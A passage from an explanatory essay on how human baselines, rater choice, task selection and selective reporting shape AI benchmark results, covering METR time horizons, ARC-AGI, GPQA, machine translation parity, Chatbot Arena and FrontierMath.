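because the horizon must double log₂(error factor) more times to make up the difference.

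| Times too long by a factor of | Delay if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 18 | 29 months | 15 months |

In a similar example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach a month 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

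Even the largest error in the table changes the forecast of when AI will be able to do a month of software work by less than two and a half years. The same error matters far more to a manager deciding what to delegate today. If the human completion times were five times too long, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing work that takes an experienced employee one day.

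### When the error grows with task length

The slope is reliable only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks, and Witkin argues that it is not. Nobody can do a one-minute task in much less than a minute, but a specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. Correcting for this would shorten the times assigned to long tasks and make progress look slower.

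Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for 16-hour tasks, which specialists would finish in 3.2 hours. On METR's scale, a rise in the horizon from one minute to 16 hours is 9.9 doublings, which take 69 months at seven months each. On the specialists' scale, the same rise is only 7.6 doublings, so each takes 9.1 months.

In January 2026 one of the 2025 paper's main authors answered this objection in a list of the measure's limitations published through METR. The answer was that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error correlated with length should not affect the doubling time much. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the error grew steadily to a factor of two over that range, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to 7.6, which supports the reply. But with a factor of five it would rise to 8.5 months, and with a factor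 of 18 to 10.2, an increase of nearly half.

The reply is also weaker for recent trends, which cover a narrower range. METR's revised estimates run from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. If the recorded times were correct at the bottom of that range but twice as long as they should be at the top, the true doubling time would be about 18% longer than estimated. The METR author passes on a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts.

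Leaving out failed attempts makes the long tasks look too short, while using people without the right speciality makes them look too long. According to METR's sensitivity analysis of March 2026, the time estimates for most of the longest tasks are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for the average baseliner, and progress is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data.

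### Few attempts and hourly pay

METR had 286 successful attempts, only about three for each task it timed. Witkin calls a sample this small and this biased "unscientific in the extreme". He also points out that METR treats each task length as exactly known when it calculates its published confidence intervals. It calculates them by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, so they would not widen even if each task had only one baseliner.

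In a March 2026 analysis, METR agreed that the intervals leave this out, and measured the noise using tasks that several people had completed. It found that 80% of individual attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fell within a factor of four. METR then added more noise, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggests that removing the noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

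Random noise has much less effect on the trend. The 2025 paper tested this by multiplying every task length by a random factor drawn from the spread of the baseliners' times, and its forecast barely changed. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Three attempts per task are too few to establish how long any one task takes, but the errors largely cancel out over a hundred or more tasks.

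Errors that all the baseliners share do not cancel out, so if everyone in METR's network is faster than the people the finding is meant to be about, recruiting more of them will not help. ErnestScribbler estimates that a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin's criticism of who the baseliners were is stronger than the criticism that they made too few attempts.

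Witkin's objection to hourly pay is harder to assess. METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so a slower worker earned more on a given task. It also offered bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Witkin reasons that the average baseliner still gained by going slowly. That holds if work was scarce, but a baseliner with another task waiting would have earned the same hourly rate on it, plus a second chance at the bonuses. Kwa and colleagues also describe people who gave up early to move on. Paying a comparable group a flat fee for the same tasks would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

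Witkin concludes that the chart cannot be saved. He later allowed, in a reply to a reader at Transformer, which published his article, that a doubter could safely conclude from the chart that AI is improving at software engineering. METR did not comment before the article appeared. In the January list, the METR author concedes several of the same weaknesses, including that top engineers would be faster, but stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The reanalyses support that trend as far as random error goes, but they give little support for quoting a single model's horizon as a precise number of hours.

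### The tasks METR has used since 2025

METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with human times fell from six to five. METR estimated times for the other 26. These long tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the best models.

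The new mix of tasks also changed the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes the change in trend to a slightly different range of task difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of updating the pool without "a rigid selection criteria". The two sets of models also differed. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but the two task collections share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than those from two independent samples.

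By the spring of 2026, this collection was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update therefore adds tasks that should take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review.

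Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The baseliners' habits may be part of the reason. If people spend up to three-quarters of a ten-minute task on the instructions, its recorded length is a poor measure of how hard the rest was.

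### Crowdworkers, graduates and panels in the ARC-AGI tests

METR has used much the same kind of people for its human baselines throughout. The ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, have had several different human baselines, and "human level" has meant something different with each.

In the original version of ARC, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public puzzles to 1,729 online crowdworkers, who averaged about 76% on the easier half and 64% on the harder half. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has listed 77% for an average crowdworker on its leaderboard and 98% for a graduate in science or engineering. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, above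 the crowdworker figure and below the graduate one. The comparison with crowdworkers is loose because they and o3 had attempted different sets of puzzles.

For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested more than 400 members of the public in person. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The foundation lists a score of 100% for this human panel and about 60% for the average participant. The selection rule guarantees the 100%, since if ten people tried each puzzle and only two solved it, the panel would still score 100% while the average person would score 20%. The panel's score shows that every puzzle is solvable. For claims about ordinary people, the 60% is the figure to compare with a model's score.

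ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. It scores a model partly on how few actions it needs compared with the second-best first-time player of each game. This baseline is closer to a top player than a typical one, so a model could play as efficiently as the typical first-time player and still score well below full marks.

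### Experts who helped choose their own test

The human score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has a similar problem. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 546 questions for *GPQA*. Two other experts in the same field then answered each question, as did three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The experts were right 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%.

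To make the Diamond set, the researchers kept questions that the experts had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had got wrong. They also kept some questions that an expert had missed, if the expert recognised the mistake after seeing the answer. The same experts' original answers to these questions were about 81% correct. The selection raised this score, a bias that the researchers cautioned about. The selection also lowered the outsiders' score to about 22%, which widened the gap between the two groups.

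OpenAI later recruited its own experts with PhDs, whose answers had not been used to choose the questions. They scored 69.7%, according to *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1. The two groups may also have differed in ability or effort, so selection may not explain the whole gap of about 11 points. The model scored about 78%, above OpenAI's experts but below the experts whose answers had been used to choose the questions.

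## Does it matter who judges the answers?

Unlike GPQA questions, translations, short stories and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers ask raters to judge them. The best-documented case of raters affecting a conclusion comes from translation. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did.

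"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave machine translations and the scores they gave human ones. The raters were bilingual crowdworkers, who saw one sentence at a time and scored from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the Chinese. Raters who overlook subtle errors make parity easier to reach under this definition, because they give good and slightly worse translations similar scores.

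The Microsoft team followed the usual practice of the annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and planted damaged translations to catch careless raters. But Toral, Castilho and colleagues pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that the team's paper gave no details of how it chose the crowdworkers or how well they knew the two languages. The team published its data, and by August 2018 two other groups had used it to test the claim.

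### Separating the raters from the context

Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-processing researchers rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. All the raters could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. On 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, both groups put the human translation first, but its lead over Microsoft's was statistically significant only among the professionals. The lead was 1.05 points among the professionals and 0.38 among the researchers; for comparison, both groups put Google Translate more than three points behind Microsoft. The groups were very small, and one of the researchers rated only 18 of the 49 documents.

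Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators as judges. Four of them picked the more accurate of the human and Microsoft translations, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles.

| What the professionals saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
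| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

Like the crowdworkers, professionals who rated one sentence at a time found no statistically significant difference between the human and machine translations. When they rated whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. In one article, the machine translation gave the same app three different names, which a rater is unlikely to notice from a single sentence.

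On accuracy, then, raters significantly preferred the human version only when they were professionals and had context. On fluency, four other professionals, who read only the English, significantly preferred the human version even for single sentences.

Part of the original result came from the test sentences rather than the raters. Half of the sentences were originally in English, and WMT's translators had translated them into Chinese. Toral and colleagues found that Microsoft's system did slightly, but not significantly, better than the human translator on these. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

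Members of both groups later combined their evidence in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which advises evaluators to use professional translators, whole documents and original source texts. They acknowledge that they had few raters. Their error count doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but only one person made it, a bilingual co-author who didn't know where each translation came from. The co-author found at least one error in 81 of the human translator's 150 sentences and in 118 of the machine's 150.

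The 2020 paper also shows that the choice of translator matters. The researchers ordered a second professional translation, which the agency edited heavily for fluency. Professional raters found no significant difference in accuracy between that version and Microsoft's, even when they could see whole articles.

### Professional and crowd rankings of the same systems

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, compared much larger crowds with professionals. They took ten sets of translations, some human and some machine, from the 2020 WMT competition for each of two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6 and could see the whole document. There were 70 crowdworkers for Chinese to English, 276 for English to German, and six professionals for each.

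The crowd and the professionals ranked the translations differently. For Chinese to English, the crowd put a machine system called THUNLP first and the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals put the human translations first and second and THUNLP seventh. For English to German, both groups put the same two human translations at the top but disagreed about a third, in which linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. The crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems, and the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine system.

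The crowd largely failed to tell the translations apart, rather than preferring the machines. All ten of its Chinese-to-English averages fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and THUNLP beat the human translation in seventh place by only 0.08 points. The professionals rated that same translation 0.31 points above THUNLP. The crowd's ranking is also noisier, because each passage had only one crowd rating but three professional ones.

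Machine translations have since overtaken human ones in these competitions, even with expert judges. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results of WMT evaluations in which experts marked every error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. For Chinese to English in 2023, it came 12th out of 16. That translation may have been weak, since the experts found errors in 87% of its passages, so the result doesn't show that machines would beat every professional. But the criticisms from 2018 apply to one system and one evaluation, and are no longer evidence that human translators are better.

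### Experts and laypeople judging language models

Results for creative writing can also reverse depending on who judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people from leading graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. In each pair, one passage was by a trained writer and the other by an AI model, both imitating the same well-known author. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers chose the AI passage for writing quality about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%, based on the odds ratios in the paper.

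After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's books, the figures rose to 58% and 70%. The groups still differed, but both now preferred ChatGPT's passages. The trained readers had also written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, so their 57% is an average of very different tastes.

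In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated 90 replies from three chatbots to medical questions that patients had posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally. Expertise may not explain this difference, because the two groups answered different questions. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on the advice. Physicians asked about clarity might also have rated the chatbots about equally.

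The choice of evaluator can have little effect on which answers are preferred but a large effect on the measured error rate. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medication. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 cases respectively, but found factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of ChatGPT's answers. The beginner found more errors than the advanced evaluator, so the differences may reflect the evaluators' strictness as much as their knowledge.

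Raters can also disagree often about individual answers and still rank the models identically. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' in 23.6% of these comparisons, and the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Yet across the whole collection, both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

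Jha warns that this stability is partly luck. Switching from experts to the crowd typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most of the six models were further apart than that. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would change rank, and with 20 models a change would be almost certain.

This calculation assumes that the shifts are random and independent between models. It also attributes all of the movement to switching groups, although two groups of crowdworkers would also differ somewhat. MultiPref cannot show by how much, because only two people of each type judged each pair. The experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so disagreement between individuals could account for much of the shift.

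### Age, politics and education

The largest study of demographic differences is HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports its results for 28 models. For the study, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States each talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and said which they preferred. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

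Participants chose their own topics, so the young and the old were not judging the same answers. If younger people asked more about programming, for example, they may have preferred a different model because of the subject rather than different standards. Chance must also explain some of the movement. Each of the 22 demographic groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, roughly 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed a larger version of the data and kept only 15 of its 33 models to ensure that the comparisons within each group were sufficiently connected. Still, Prolific recruited groups of similar size, so chance alone does not easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity.

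*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, used written scenarios to compare two chatbots, Verity and Max. Preferences reversed with education. Among the more educated participants, 64% preferred Verity, compared with only 28% of the less educated. Some participants found Verity too passive because it recommended rest, and several felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value.

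Other studies have found no demographic difference. *HumT DumT* (2025) examines how much people want a chatbot to sound like a human, partly using PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with details about the raters. People generally preferred the less human-like answers, and this preference did not vary significantly with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. However, as Jha notes, no two people in PRISM rated the same answer, so this comparison does not hold the outputs fixed either.

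### When the choice of rater should matter

Raters who judge whether an answer is correct need to know enough to spot errors. A representative sample of the public, however large, would be a poor choice for checking drug doses.

Specialists have no special authority on matters of taste or contested values, so raters should come from the target population. A company that plans to offer a medical chatbot to Indians with little schooling will learn little from graduates about whether those users will like it, although it still needs doctors to check the advice. Ratings of "quality" often mix questions of taste or values with questions that require expertise, which makes it harder to decide who should give them.

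When there is a reliable answer key, it does not matter who marks the answers, because anyone who applies the key correctly gets the same score. The choice of people does matter if they write the key or supply the human baseline. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares language models with people at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Local students were right 80.8% of the time and crowdworkers 69.0%, so a model that scored 75% would beat the crowdworkers but not the students. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language scored 68.5%, so declared expertise did not predict better performance. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of this expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

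The choice of judge should also matter less when one answer is clearly better. Professionals and researchers both put Google Translate last in 2018, and all three evaluators preferred the physicians' advice on medication. But Jha found that in MultiPref, the experts and the crowd disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. A model that is better on average can still give the worse answer to a particular question, so a large gap between models doesn't guarantee that raters will agree on individual answers.

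### How raters affect automated judges

Many developers now use an automated judge, a language model that rates other models' answers in place of people. To justify this, they usually collect human ratings on a sample of answers, measure how often the judge's ratings match, and then use it to score thousands of new answers. If the human raters preferred simple, confident answers, this check will favour a judge that also rates such answers highly, and that preference will affect the scores of answers no person has rated.

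A claim that a judge "agrees with humans 80% of the time" therefore means little unless the developer says which humans. On the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the crowd workers were unanimous and so were the experts, a judge that always copied the crowd's choice would have 100% agreement with humans if the developer had hired the crowd, but 76.4% if it had hired the experts. The audits of language-processing papers found that authors often leave out who was eligible to rate.

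Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared an LLM judge with specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. The judge agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Random choices would agree about half the time, so the judge did only moderately better than chance.

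Jha compared three newer judges with both groups of raters in MultiPref. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places, all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Over all comparisons the gap was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Technical choices can matter far more. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, its verdict stayed the same on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

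Translation researchers face the same problem with automatic metrics, programs that score translations. Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics entered in WMT's 2020 competition with WMT's own human ratings and with errors marked by professional translators. The ranking of the metrics changed completely between the two, so the choice of human ratings could change which metric a developer picked. For English to German, the metrics' average correlation was 0.54 with WMT's ratings and 0.88 with the professionals'. Most metrics matched the professionals' ranking of the translation systems better than WMT's human ratings did. The professionals also used a different method from WMT's raters, so expertise may explain only part of the improvement.

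Many metrics score a translation by comparing it with a human one, so the score also depends on the human translator. When Kim and colleagues put wrong names in the human translations, none of the metrics they tested reliably detected the change. In a ranking of nine systems, these errors reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

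## How does the choice of tasks and results change a ranking?

A ranking can change even when nobody disputes the scores, because someone has to decide which tests the models take, which versions of each model appear in the table, and whether failures are counted alongside successes. Researchers often choose the tests casually, as the many convenience samples in Bean and colleagues' review show.

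### Picking the datasets

The clearest measurement of how the choice of datasets can change a ranking comes from time-series forecasting, which means predicting the next values in a sequence, such as monthly tourist numbers, from the earlier ones. Researchers who propose a new forecasting model typically test it on three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how much a favourable choice of datasets could improve a model's rank. They ran 13 models, from simple statistical formulas to neural networks, on 13 standard datasets, ranked the models by percentage error on different subsets of those datasets, and noted the best rank each model could reach.

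There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13. Six of the 13 models (46%) ranked first under at least one of these choices, and 77% ranked in the top three under at least one. With only three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%, but 77% of the models could still reach the top three.

These figures describe what a determined author could do. The chance that four datasets chosen in good faith will mislead is lower. Selective choice of datasets could also help some models more than others. Informer and TCN, both neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset, and TCN could still come first on six datasets chosen to favor it. ETS, an older statistical method, had one of the two best median ranks, and its rank varied much less.

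*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for sorting sequences into categories, includes a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every sequence before applying the standard technique. The method beat the standard technique on all 20 datasets that the archive's curators had picked for the purpose, but it was no improvement on the whole archive. This kind of selection only requires a large enough pool, since a method that loses on three-quarters of 85 datasets still has 21 wins to report.

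The curators were responding to a paper that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets and described them only as "small-scale". The choice may have had an innocent reason, but the curators point out that an outsider cannot tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after they saw the results.

### When a selective test is sound

Test-makers who keep only hard questions are also selecting, often for a good reason. Suppose two models both answer 900 easy questions correctly, but on 100 hard ones the first gets 60 right and the second 40. They score 96% and 94% over all 1,000 questions, but 60% and 40% on the hard questions alone. The easy questions make up nine-tenths of the test and don't help distinguish the models, so a test-maker who wants to separate strong models should drop them. However, the test-maker then can't estimate how the models do on ordinary questions.

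A filter can also handicap particular models. Suppose two equally good models each fail a fifth of the questions, independently of one another, and the test-maker keeps only the questions that the first model failed. If both models repeat their earlier answers, the first scores zero and the second about 80%, so the second would look far better to readers who didn't know about the filter. Kelly and colleagues spread this handicap across five models in *Humanity's First Exam*, and they published the rule, so readers know which models to make allowances for.

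Revising a test has similar effects, as METR found when a new mix of tasks shortened its estimated doubling time. Scores from two versions of a test may not be comparable even if both versions are good.

### The two scores of OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, when most rival models solved about 2%. The research institute Epoch AI, which built the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* attributes the difference to changes in both the model and the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) or let the model do more computing on each problem.

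The change in problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's result of 25% came from an earlier set of 180 problems, which means o3 solved 45. Epoch AI's result came from a later set that, according to Our World in Data, had 290 private problems. If the later set included all 180 earlier problems, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 additions, it would have scored 15.5%. On those assumptions, the new problems account for at most about 10 of the 15 points. If o3 solved the additions half as often as the original problems, it would have scored about 20%, and the change would account for about 5 points.

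The way OpenAI ran the model could explain the whole gap between its higher December score for o3 and Epoch AI's score. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. Both December scores presumably came from the same problems, so a change of test isn't needed to explain the lower one. The higher score appears to have come from a version of o3 that used more computing than the one OpenAI released. The scores alone don't show how much of the gap came from the extra computing and how much from any other differences between the two versions.

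So OpenAI had disclosed the lower figure, but it was overlooked as people repeated the higher one. Using the lower figure would have reduced OpenAI's lead without changing the ranking, since 10% was still about five times what most rivals had scored.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI conceded that it had not communicated this clearly enough. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained o3 on the answers, but readers of a ranking would want to know that only one competitor could study the questions in advance.

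The number of attempts also matters. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 120 runs of various models and counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it. By that measure, the models solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. This is a reasonable estimate of what models of the time could solve between them, but it isn't comparable to one model's score from one run. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so older scores partly reflect faulty questions.

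### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose which of their models to put forward. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from pairwise contests. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

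P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the site let some companies enter several unnamed variants of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew private testing was possible.

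Publishing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score contains random error because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked, and the highest score usually belongs to a variant whose error raised it. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected error depends only on σ and the number of variants.

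An experiment that Singh and colleagues ran on the site gives a realistic σ. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, σ is about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected error of the best score | In points, if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
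| 3 | 0.85σ | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |

Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart on the leaderboard. A difference that small barely changes how often a model should win, but scores were so close together that four other models ranked between the two copies.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice and report much larger gains, but their figures conflict. They give a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 in the fuller account. Random error alone can't plausibly explain either figure. For the best of ten equally good variants to gain 100 points, σ would have to be about 65.

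The larger gains make sense if the variants differ in quality, as they do in the simulation. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and σ is still 11. The winner's published score will be about 35 points above the average variant's true score. About 27 of those points are real, because the company has found a variant that voters prefer, and about 8 are luck. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and that gap probably reflects both a real difference in quality and luck.

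The site's organisers, LMArena, disputed much of the paper. They said they had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, and that a developer who submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. They also argued that a company that picks the best of several different models ends up with a better model, so its higher score is real. They promised a new method for deciding how often each model appears, but declined to publish scores for unreleased models, saying that outsiders cannot test those models themselves.

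LMArena's argument holds for the 27 points but not for the 8. The organisers could remove the 8 points by discarding the votes a company used to choose its variant and scoring the chosen variant on new votes. Fairness would still be a question, because a developer who enters only one model can't choose among variants or benefit from a lucky score. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. With three equal variants, the expected error would be 9 points instead of 22.

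Private variants also give developers training data, because every variant receives prompts from the site's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. Part of a high arena score may therefore come from familiarity with what arena users tend to ask.

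Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

### Two votes at the top

First place on such a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examines which votes most affect the arena's ranking. In one set of arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, replaced GPT-4-1106-preview with GPT-4-0125-preview in first place.

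In both votes, a user preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4-0125-preview. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unexpected defeats like these lower a model's estimated score the most. Losing a matchup it should win 76% of the time lowers the score about three times as much as losing one it should win 24% of the time.

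The researchers were looking for the most damaging votes, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever have this effect. The two models were also versions of the same product, GPT-4. The finding is best read as evidence of a near tie, which a numbered list hides unless it includes margins of error. If two votes can decide first place, so can an error of a few points from private variants.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

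People use lists of solved mathematics problems to judge how capable a model is, and for that they need to know how many problems it attempted. This is true even though a correct proof stays correct however many other problems the model failed to solve.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems, which it called "a selection" in the announcement, reprinted by Human Progress. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but gave no figure for the problems it tried and failed to solve. A month later the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. If so, the success rate was about 2%. If the failures also cost as much as the successes, each result cost under $100,000 with the failures included.

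OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had given the model for the next large release. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these fall into 372 families of results and that, according to OpenAI's repository, the model had been given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the results down further.

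| What is counted | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Problems solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |

The figure of 722 manuscripts doesn't belong in this table, because many problems have more than one manuscript. Dividing it by 4,000 would give 18%, almost twice the true rate. The counts also changed slightly when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

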